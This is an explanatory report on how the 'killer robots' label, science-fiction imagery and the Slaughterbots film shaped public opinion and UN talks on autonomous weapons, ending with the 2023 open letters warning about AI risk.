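Overall, 55 per cent opposed the weapons, 26 per cent were in favour and 18 per cent were unsure. Nearly 40 per cent of the whole sample were strongly opposed, and 53 per cent supported a campaign to ban them. The wording made almost no difference to either answer.

With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It is unlikely to have missed a large one, which is what the critics alleged. The two wordings were also more alike than they sound, because everyone read about machines choosing their own targets. Carpenter thinks people find the idea frightening whatever it is called, which would explain the result.

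People's written comments support Carpenter, though she had coded only about half of them at that point. The most common reason for opposing the weapons was that machines cannot match human judgement of a situation, although many people also called the idea terrifying or repulsive. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Carpenter also found the strongest opposition among active-duty troops, but a sample of 1,000 adults probably includes only a handful of them.

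Some readers had the opposite worry. One told Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva that comic-book language would make a serious issue easy to belittle. She replied that she had wanted to test for both effects and found little sign of either.

In 2018 Carpenter and Kevin Young published a study of science fiction, which they summarise on Good Authority, a political science site. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons, to bring the films to mind, and half afterwards. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

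People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition further, but only among the most devoted viewers. This is weaker evidence than the overall result because Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random but could not assign who likes science fiction, and fans may differ from other people in many ways. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears.

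### Horowitz and the "public conscience"

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how firm the opposition was. He repeated a version of Carpenter's question and got a similar result, with 48 per cent opposed, 38 per cent in favour and 15 per cent unsure. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

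Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the "public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, which has been part of the law of war since 1899. The clause protects people in cases that no treaty covers, under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch had invoked it in *Losing Humanity*, so opinion polls became part of the legal case for a ban.

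Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva (2016) that Horowitz had given people reasons instead of asking for theirs. All the reasons favoured the weapons, and nobody read about dead civilians or malfunctioning robots. She thought he had measured when people will set aside their conscience for a practical advantage, not the conscience itself.

In his reply, Horowitz said he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answers may not be settled opinions, and he wanted to see how they responded to the arguments politicians would probably make. He left out unfavourable descriptions, which he expected to increase opposition, because Carpenter had already shown that the public was opposed. He also criticised Carpenter's own question, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. Horowitz added in *Building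 social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a longer version of the reply, that nothing in the Martens Clause excludes moral judgements based on consequences.

Carpenter replied that she objected only to the conclusion about the law, not to survey experiments. That part of the dispute is hard to settle with a survey because lawyers disagree about what the clause means. Horowitz's method is more useful for studying the effect of framing, since governments that want these weapons will make the same arguments he tested.

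But Carpenter was right that he tested only one side. She cites Sarah Kreps's research on polls about remote-controlled drones. Support fell when pollsters stopped telling people that the strikes were legal and effective, and fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties. Campaigners can probably change opinions with arguments too, even if their label does not.

Carpenter wrote that 50 per cent of Horowitz's respondents stayed strongly opposed after reading the favourable descriptions. That figure looks odd because only 48 per cent were opposed without reading them, so she may have been citing only one version of the question.

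### Fewer mistakes, more support

A newer experiment gives a clearer idea of which arguments matter. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a paper in *Security Studies*, reports a June 2022 survey of 999 Americans. The respondents read about a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

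| Risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Respondents who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 7 per cent |
| The same for both drones | About 13 per cent |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 60 per cent |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 65 per cent |

Only the 7 per cent is a published share. The other figures are estimates based on the article's odds ratios. Even so, the change is far larger than any Carpenter found when she varied the label.

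A fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. They were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. The researchers also asked 300 other people to estimate the chance of a mistake, and the average estimates were about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one.

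Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on a belief that machines make more mistakes. This is awkward for the campaign, which began by arguing that robots could not tell civilians from soldiers. The researchers doubt that public support for a ban would last if autonomous weapons became more accurate than those under human control. But about a third of respondents still chose the remote-controlled drone when they read that it was much more likely than the autonomous one to hit civilians.

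### Opinion outside the United States

The widest polls come from the campaign. In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 per cent of opponents agreed that letting machines decide to kill would "cross a moral line", while 42 per cent were worried about technical failures. In the American experiment, by contrast, the risk of mistakes mattered most. The difference may arise because people are readier to agree with a moral statement than to act on it when civilians would be harmed.

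Academic research has since found more tolerance of autonomous weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, who rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. In every country, the lowest-rated use was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

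The description of the weapon probably accounts for part of the gap between this survey and the Ipsos poll. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a defensive system attacking "enemy units", and they expect an offensive weapon would have met more resistance. Their survey also took place seven years later, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in a different set of countries, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to wording.

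The study also shows limits to what the killer robots frame can explain. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions gave lower ratings to the fully autonomous weapon, but not to the six uses taken together. The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society in general.

Science fiction may affect what people can picture more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest about the future of AI and robots. Asked to imagine a bad future, many named *The Terminator*, in which a robot assassin hunts humans, and about a third used film titles as shorthand. They described good futures only vaguely. Most did not expect the films to come true, but thought that milder versions of the same problems might. The interviews were not about weapons,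 but they may help explain why a label like "killer robots" adds so little, since most people can already picture such machines.

### The making of Slaughterbots

In Russell (2022), an account of his years in the debate, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes that *Terminator* images in the press misled people into thinking that autonomous weapons were science fiction. He had also come to see the early emphasis on accidentally hitting civilians as a strategic mistake. In a 2015 talk at the CCW, he warned instead that small armed drones would be cheap and that somebody could launch a million at once, because no operator has to guide each one. He called them weapons of mass destruction.

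Russell thought slides alone would not win the argument. He made *Slaughterbots* with Space Digital, a British film and effects company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, paid for it. The film, which lasts about eight minutes, opens with the head of an arms company showing an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. He says a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unidentified attackers then use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end and says the technologies already exist.

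The film changed the campaign's argument as well as its images. The robots in *Losing Humanity* were dangerous because they might mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. The film's drones kill exactly the people someone has chosen, so better sensors would make them more dangerous. The comparison with weapons of mass destruction has a firmer basis for these drones than it had for landmines, because a swarm might kill thousands.

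The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017, at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event during the first session of the CCW's expert group. In December, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, wrote in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that it had received more than two million views. By April 2018 the Future of Life Institute was claiming about 60 million, according to Davey's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018).

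The two numbers may count different things, since the smaller one matches the YouTube figure and the larger one may include copies on other sites. The institute, which had paid for the film, did not explain its count. Neither number measures how many people watched to the end or what they thought afterwards.

### Could it happen?

Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. He called the film effective propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that engineers could build such drones. His objection, reprinted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), was that the story depends on four assumptions:

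- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought the film's assumptions ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". Armies were already working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and he wrote that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the smaller ones, but Scharre replied that defenders could use several layers of protection. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because it would not stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude weapons. It might not even cover the drones in the film, because they are quite good at hitting only their targets.

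Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because the number of weapons in an attack can grow without more people to control them. They argued that earlier arms treaties were evidence against the claim that a ban would fail, and called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

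In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre concluded that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and societies would react, which is much harder to test. He expected armed groups to carry out more drone attacks, and mentioned 13 home-made drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He did not expect these groups to kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

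Other evidence has mostly supported Russell on feasibility, which Scharre had not disputed. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre fired a three-gram explosive charge at a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. A writer on Lawfare, a national security site, estimated that the drone's computer would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube and thought defences were limited.

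Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. A Kargu is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive. The case shows autonomous weapons in use within three years of the film, but they were a manufacturer's product used in a civil war, not by terrorists to kill half a city.

### The press and the diplomats

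The label may have influenced journalists more than the public. Campaigners told Carpenter that they had chosen it mainly to attract the media, and she thought it had worked. The name invited science-fiction imagery such as pictures of the Terminator, but *Friday Nerd Blegging* attributes most of that imagery to journalists and independent bloggers rather than the campaign groups.

Russell writes that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually replaced the Terminator in news stories. This is quite possible, but he gives no figures. It could be checked by counting both kinds of picture in newspaper archives from before and after November 2017. In a more critical article, *Why the Effort to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ in Warfare Is Misguided*, Callender (2017) called the film "sensationalist" and part of a "shock campaign" that included a website for the fictional arms company.

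The evidence on whether diplomats changed their minds is only anecdotal. Russell recalls that at the Geneva meeting the Russian ambassador angrily asked him, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Campaigners, including Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates, had earlier given a similar estimate of 20 to 30 years. Russell had thought that estimate far too long, because his colleagues in robotics expected the weapons within 18 months.

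The Indian ambassador Amandeep Gill, who chaired the expert group, told the meeting that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge. Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* quotes the remark next to its account of the film but does not say Gill was replying to the film. He may have been answering several years of headlines. Either way, he evidently thought he had to calm the discussion.

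Governments' positions also provide little evidence of whether the label or the film changed opinions. Davey counted 26 countries in favour of a ban at the end of the April 2018 session, including four that had joined that week. Only five had asked for one in 2014, so the list was growing well before most viewers saw the film. France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States still rejected negotiations on a new treaty.

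The Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, shortly before the CCW's December 2021 review conference, according to CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021). The film shows further attacks on civilians and promotes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross had called for that May. The conference did not agree to negotiate.

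## Did the imagery distort the talks on autonomous weapons?

The science-fiction imagery probably did some harm in the early years of the talks by giving reluctant governments an easy reason to dismiss the subject, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of a treaty. In September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a dry, technical definition of autonomous weapons, and two months later Russia still refused to negotiate. Copying the landmine campaign caused campaigners a more lasting problem, because its methods suited a different kind of weapon.

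### The case for distortion

Rosert and Sauer compared the landmine and laser campaigns with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and found the newer campaign's strategy "suboptimal". They call its name "a double-edged sword". The name attracts press coverage, routinely illustrated with the Terminator. But it also makes the weapons seem futuristic, so opponents of a ban can call the talks premature.

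Rosert and Sauer's larger question is whether a frame suits the weapon it describes. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether it suits its audience. Landmines and blinding lasers are recognisable objects, and each causes a characteristic injury. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and the same weapon may be more autonomous in one task than in another. An autonomous drone may look just like a remote-controlled one, and it causes the same wounds. Stigmatisation depends on a clear distinction between the disreputable weapon and ordinary ones, which is hard to make for autonomous weapons.

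The legal argument also fitted autonomous weapons badly. Better sensors could undercut the claim that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The weapons do violate the idea that people must control the use of force, but that idea was not yet an established rule of the law of war, so campaigners had less existing law on which to base their demand.

Rosert and Sauer therefore advise campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity. They also recommend calling for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They expect the public to react more strongly to the dignity argument, though the survey evidence is mixed.

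In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), the political scientists Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek go further and argue that the campaign's success in alarming people worked against it. They call the problem "over-securitization", where securitisation means turning an issue into a security threat that seems to demand urgent action. In their account, the campaign won a wide range of supporters and deepened the public's sense of danger, but neither led to a ban. They argue that campaigners used *The Terminator* to help simplify a complicated technology, which misled the public and made the demand for a ban easier for governments to dismiss. They don't oppose a ban, but they suggest an expert-led debate with more modest aims.

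The comparison with earlier campaigns is weaker than it looks. The claim that states concluded the bans on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers in much less than a decade each depends on when the count starts. Sweden first proposed a laser ban in 1973, 22 years before states adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. It is also hard to tell whether over-securitisation caused a campaign to fail. A campaign that frightened people but lost because powerful governments wanted the weapons would leave much the same record.

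Charli Carpenter's 2016 article on science fiction and the campaign against autonomous weapons draws on interviews with campaigners and her own observation of their events. She found that science fiction eased conversation between people who disagreed, but could also get in the way of policy. Her method is good for learning how people talked, but less useful for learning what governments decided, which has to come from the negotiation record.

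### "Such weapons do not exist yet"

People dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction before the campaign began. Governments had dismissed blinding lasers the same way, though nobody had given those a lurid name. Any proposal to ban a weapon before armies use it seems to draw this response.

The campaign's demand gave as much cause for the complaint as its name did. Its founders asked for a "pre-emptive" ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which implies that the weapons do not exist yet.

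Whether such weapons already existed depended on the definition. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, can loiter for hours until it detects a radar signal, then destroy the source. Rosert and Sauer count it as fully autonomous because it selects and attacks its target without human intervention. Solovyeva and Hynek exclude it because it follows a prewritten script and attacks radars rather than people. They point out that in 2012 Human Rights Watch treated the Harpy as a precursor. Excluding the Harpy let campaigners describe their ban as preventive. It also suited governments that owned such weapons and did not want to discuss them.

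The United States and Israel had a practical reason for insisting on the words "emerging technologies" in the CCW's first mandate, since the wording directed the talks away from their existing arsenals. The phrase also fitted the popular picture of robots from the future.

According to Stuart Russell, the Russian ambassador complained in 2017 that the meeting was discussing science fiction. By September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate was telling the CCW that he already saw "big advantages" in these weapons. Russia had first opposed new rules because the weapons were too far off, and now opposed them because the weapons were useful. The science-fiction remark therefore looks more like a convenient reply than the reason for Russia's position, although Russell is the only source for the remark.

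### Disputes over the definition

The definitions that governments and campaigners proposed differ most in whether they cover weapons that armies already have.

| Year | Whose definition | What counts as an autonomous weapon | Does it cover weapons already in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US Department of Defense | One that selects and engages targets without human intervention | Yes, including the Harpy |
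| 2013 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | A "fully autonomous" weapon that operates without human supervision | Not in the campaign's view |
| 2018 | China | One that nobody can control or switch off, and that learns beyond what people expect | No |
| 2021 | Stop Killer Robots | One that, once activated, applies force without further human approval, with sensors determining the target, time and place | Yes |
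| 2026 | CCW expert group | One that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator's intervention | Apparently yes |

Of the definitions governments proposed, China's is the closest to a film robot and the most likely to have come from science fiction. In a working paper for the April 2018 session, its delegation listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances or targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

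But China had good reasons to choose such a definition regardless of the imagery. No army wants a weapon that it cannot switch off and that kills indiscriminately, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it planned to build. According to Rosert and Sauer, observers also took China's signals from that session to mean support for a ban on use alone. China knew that autonomous weapons were not just a matter for the future, because in 2013 it had suggested that the talks also cover existing technologies. The imagery may have made the definition sound more reasonable to other delegates, but it was probably not why China chose it.

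The word "lethal" in the official name of the talks resembles "killer" and may also have distorted them, but it did not start with the campaign. Solovyeva and Hynek cite academics who were already writing about "lethal autonomous systems" in 2010, and the campaign's launch text called the weapons "fully autonomous" without describing them as lethal. Rosert and Sauer object to the word because autonomy raises serious questions even when nobody dies. A drone that destroys a hospital's power supply, for instance, might never kill anyone directly.

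Negotiators have since limited the damage. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), defined the weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", and added that using a system for non-lethal purposes does not exclude it from the definition. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a January meeting at which the chair explained the latest changes to observers. The changes concerned words such as "functionally", "operator" and "loss of life", and the talks by then had little to do with robots in films.

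The text of September 2026 settled two further questions. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, set out its meaning for the record on the final day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript:

- A system counts if it "is capable of" acting without an operator, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.
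- A system does not escape the definition because people have told it what class of target to look for. If it chooses for itself which objects within that class to attack, it still counts. The case is different when the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

On this reading, a commander uses an autonomous weapon if he sends a drone to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley, but not if he sends it after a tank column his staff have already found. An anti-missile battery with an automatic mode also seems to count, even if its crew usually approves each shot. Solovyeva and Hynek would exclude the battery and the Harpy, partly because both were designed to attack objects.

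This definition is much closer to the Pentagon's 2012 definition than to any image of a killer robot. Rosert and Sauer trace the later definitions used by the campaign and the Red Cross to the same American document. The Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the definition in the draft report circulated that July as workable and principled. The Red Cross wants a treaty, so it did not think the technical approach had weakened the definition.

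Solovyeva and Hynek argue that complexity lay "at the very heart of the problem", and the agreement is also the best test of that argument. A year earlier, Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had listed the definition among the main disagreements and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. The group did reach consensus, and the definition was no longer an obstacle. If the definition had been the main obstacle, it should have been easier to start negotiations at the review conference that November.

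The test is imperfect because the agreement was loose. In den Bosch called the paragraph a "working characterization", and Turkey stated for the record that it was descriptive and left future understandings open. Some governments may have accepted it only because it committed them to nothing. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, states had not fully agreed on a definition because policymakers struggled to say exactly what worried them, governments distrusted each other, and the debate had narrowed to whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign bears some responsibility for that narrowing, since it organised its work around a treaty from the start.

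Some critics still think the definition focuses on the wrong question. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2016 survey experiment on support for autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people need to understand a weapon's degree of autonomy rather than whether it is autonomous. Their objection is close to Rosert and Sauer's, and a yes-or-no definition cannot fully meet it. Negotiators can deal with degrees of autonomy outside the definition by asking for more or less human control depending on the weapon and the situation.

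### From the machine to the human

The early discussions are the clearest sign that the imagery affected the talks. According to Rosert and Sauer, they described the weapons in human terms and included philosophical questions about cognition and free will. A drone can pick its own target without either, but the talks turned only later to practical questions about how people and machines should work together and how much people need to be involved at each stage of an attack.

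Article 36, the British group that helped found the campaign, did much to bring about this change. It proposed "meaningful human control" as the test, so that governments could discuss what people must do without first agreeing on what a robot is. Rosert and Sauer think the attention to human control "put a damper on the futurism" of the label. They also call the concept fuzzy, and by 2020 they thought most governments supported it only in words.

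The requirement slowly became more specific. In their 2023 report, the experts asked states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and to train the people in charge, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By September 2025 the chair's draft included "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Delegates were still arguing about what this meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The phrase looks like a compromise, since "control" was the campaign's word and the Pentagon had asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its 2012 directive.

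This compromise dropped the word "meaningful". UNODA's programme for the September 2026 session included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The final text says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But Turkey declared that this created no new legal standard and did not demand constant direct control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

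Shifting the focus from machines to people made agreement easier, partly because it changed what governments disagreed about. They now argue little about whether a given weapon is a robot and more about how much control is enough, which is closer to what the rules would have to settle.

### What governments wanted

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the major powers' positions, in which innovation, military advantage and preserving great-power status "appear paramount". This is an expert's overall judgement in a short briefing, but it fits the record of September 2026 well.

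On the last day of that session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive changes to the text. The *Washington Post* reported this based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a fuller summary of the report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that the two governments brought about ten lawyers each, almost twice as many people as other delegations had. The cameras were off, civil society observers had left the room, and small delegations could not keep up with the edits.

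Xinhua has an interest in publicising American and Russian obstruction, but Human Rights Watch lists most of the same deletions. The two governments removed references to predictability, reliability and ethics. According to the *Post*, they also removed a requirement that people review AI-selected military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text no longer mentions explainability, traceability, or the design and development of the weapons.

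None of these changes was a response to fear of killer robots. Predictability and reliability are the kind of modest engineering standards that critics of the imagery want the talks to focus on, and they did no better than the campaign's demands. Some of their substance may remain in the text, because in den Bosch told diplomats a week later that it still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

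American domestic policy explains the deletions better than the imagery does. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. According to Xinhua's summary, several provisions of the existing version, which the Biden administration issued in 2023, resembled the ones that disappeared from the UN text. American diplomats were therefore removing safeguards from an international document while their own government was reconsidering them. The American vote at the General Assembly also switched from yes to no between 2024 and 2025, after a change of president, while the campaign's name and films stayed the same.

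Turkey explained its position at length without mentioning science fiction. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the text could refer only to states' existing duties, and noted that Turkey was not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. She asked that nothing in the report restrict legitimate research and industrial activity or require anyone to share source code. Turkish firms make the Kargu, one of the best-known attack drones of this kind, which is enough to explain the concern about industry. Turkey also said it had consistently opposed a binding treaty.

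India is the least clear case. Its ambassador, Amandeep Gill, said in 2017 that robots were not taking over the world, but he was speaking as chair of the expert group, and India's opposition to negotiations came four years later. His remark is therefore not evidence that the imagery influenced India's position.

### What the picture left out

The imagery may have narrowed the subject of the talks more than it misled anyone. The picture of a killer robot draws attention to weapons that fire without a person pulling the trigger. But armies also use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets to an officer, who may approve them in seconds. Such a system can fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because an officer approves the targets, even if he barely reviews the suggestions.

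SIPRI notes that diplomats have historically discussed military AI in terms of autonomous weapons, and that wider uses have received increasing attention only since 2023. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to bring the two discussions together. The deleted requirement that people review targets chosen by AI would have partly connected them.

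The campaign was not solely responsible for the narrow scope. The Pentagon's definition also focuses on weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, and the CCW covers particular weapons rather than how armies make decisions. Still, if the campaign had used a different image of the danger, such as an officer approving a list of names without reading it, it might have pushed governments to consider military decision-making more broadly sooner.

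### The campaign's defence

Campaigners can reply that there would have been no talks without a vivid danger. Despite their criticism, Rosert and Sauer report "near unanimity among governments" that civil society put autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. Governments of the global South in particular often acknowledge the campaign's influence. Solovyeva and Hynek accept that a simple, alarming message may have been the only way to win a quick preventive ban.

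There is good evidence that the campaign mattered, but weaker evidence that the label did. The name "killer robots" became prominent at about the same time as Human Rights Watch brought its reputation and contacts to the cause, so the two effects are hard to separate. Noel Sharkey had been getting newspaper coverage of robots since 2007 without persuading any government to hold talks, so stigma was clearly not enough, though it may have been necessary.

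The label still helps with the press, since few newspapers would lead with the expert group's title. When the experts agreed their text in September 2026, AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) introduced the weapons as "'killer robots' to their critics".

The campaign has kept its label but changed its arguments. By 2021 it had mostly stopped saying "fully autonomous" and was describing weapons that armies could already use. Rosert and Sauer found that the campaign's 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty was already moving towards a duty of human control, a year before they recommended that course. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts that responsibility and accountability would be meaningful only if people had meaningful control over the weapons. Better sensors would not answer this argument, because it is about chains of command.

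The campaign has also taken up "digital dehumanisation", its term for machines reducing people to data and then acting on the result. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* has pages on this idea, and on race, gender and technology workers. The idea fits autonomous weapons better than the image of a robot army does, because a weapon that attacks anyone matching a sensor profile is an extreme case of it. It also links the weapons to software that people already encounter in civilian life, which makes them harder to dismiss as science fiction.

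The newer frame has had little success in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch, the September text narrowed its scope from all of international law to the law of war. That leaves out human rights law, under which it would be easiest to object to sorting people by data. On the first day of the session, Stop Killer Robots had held a side event titled "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed". Rosert and Sauer may still be right that dignity is a better argument against these weapons than inaccuracy, but the forum decides by consensus, and two governments were able to remove the reference to ethics in a day.

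## How did the 2023 open letters on frontier AI reach heads of government?

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of scientists and company executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded the same day, and on 7 June his government announced an international summit on AI safety. By September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had both referred to the warning in speeches.

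Leaders clearly noticed the letters, but it is harder to show that they caused the summit, because Sunak had discussed "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies six days before the warning came out.

### The open letter as a campaign device

Campaigning by open letter takes few resources. The organisers write a text, collect well-known signatures and give both to the press. They need no member organisations or national branches, and people who would never work together can sign because they are agreeing only to a text. But signatories seldom lobby delegations or comment on drafts, so others have to follow up.

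Scientists had appealed to governments about weapons before. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, pointed to the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb urged the American government in 1945 not to use it on Japan without warning. Both documents were secret at the time, and neither stopped the bombing. Peter Asaro (2015), a co-founder of ICRAC, made a similar comparison in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, noting that Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell made their public appeal ten years after Hiroshima.

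Asaro was writing about a new letter from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that later paid for *Slaughterbots*. AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires at the end of July 2015. By then, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The signatories, who included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They worried most about an arms race, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had ranked low among its concerns.

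The letter also used grafting. The signatories recalled that chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space (Future of Life Institute (2015)). AI researchers could therefore object to a use of their work without seeming disloyal to their field. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, told a reporter that the experts building the technology wanted nothing to do with autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. By January 2016, more than 3,000 researchers had signed.

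Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2014, so the 2015 letter cannot have put the issue on the diplomatic agenda. The letter gave an existing coalition a new group of supporters, and the coalition did the lobbying.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute published another open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. This time no coalition was lobbying governments on the subject, and no forum had it on its agenda. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a much shorter one ten weeks later.

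| | AI weapons letter, July 2015 | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | That governments and others treat the risk as a "global priority" |
| Comparison | Bans on chemical and biological weapons and blinding lasers | Limits on human cloning, eugenics and some virus research | Pandemics and nuclear war |
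| Prominent signatories | Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was about a page long and covered many dangers. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs or replace humanity, and described AI companies as "locked in an out-of-control race". It called for a public and verifiable pause, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large amounts of computing power, independent audits, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

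More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March, including the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total has since reached 31,810. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose work the pause would have interrupted, did not sign. No leading company stopped training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

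All three of those chief executives signed the 22-word extinction statement, which declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and said they wanted to "open up discussion".

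The statement probably drew much of its appeal from making no specific demand, because an executive could sign it without slowing any project and a prime minister could repeat it without promising a law. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included professors from Chinese universities, experts on pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. No leaders from Meta had signed.

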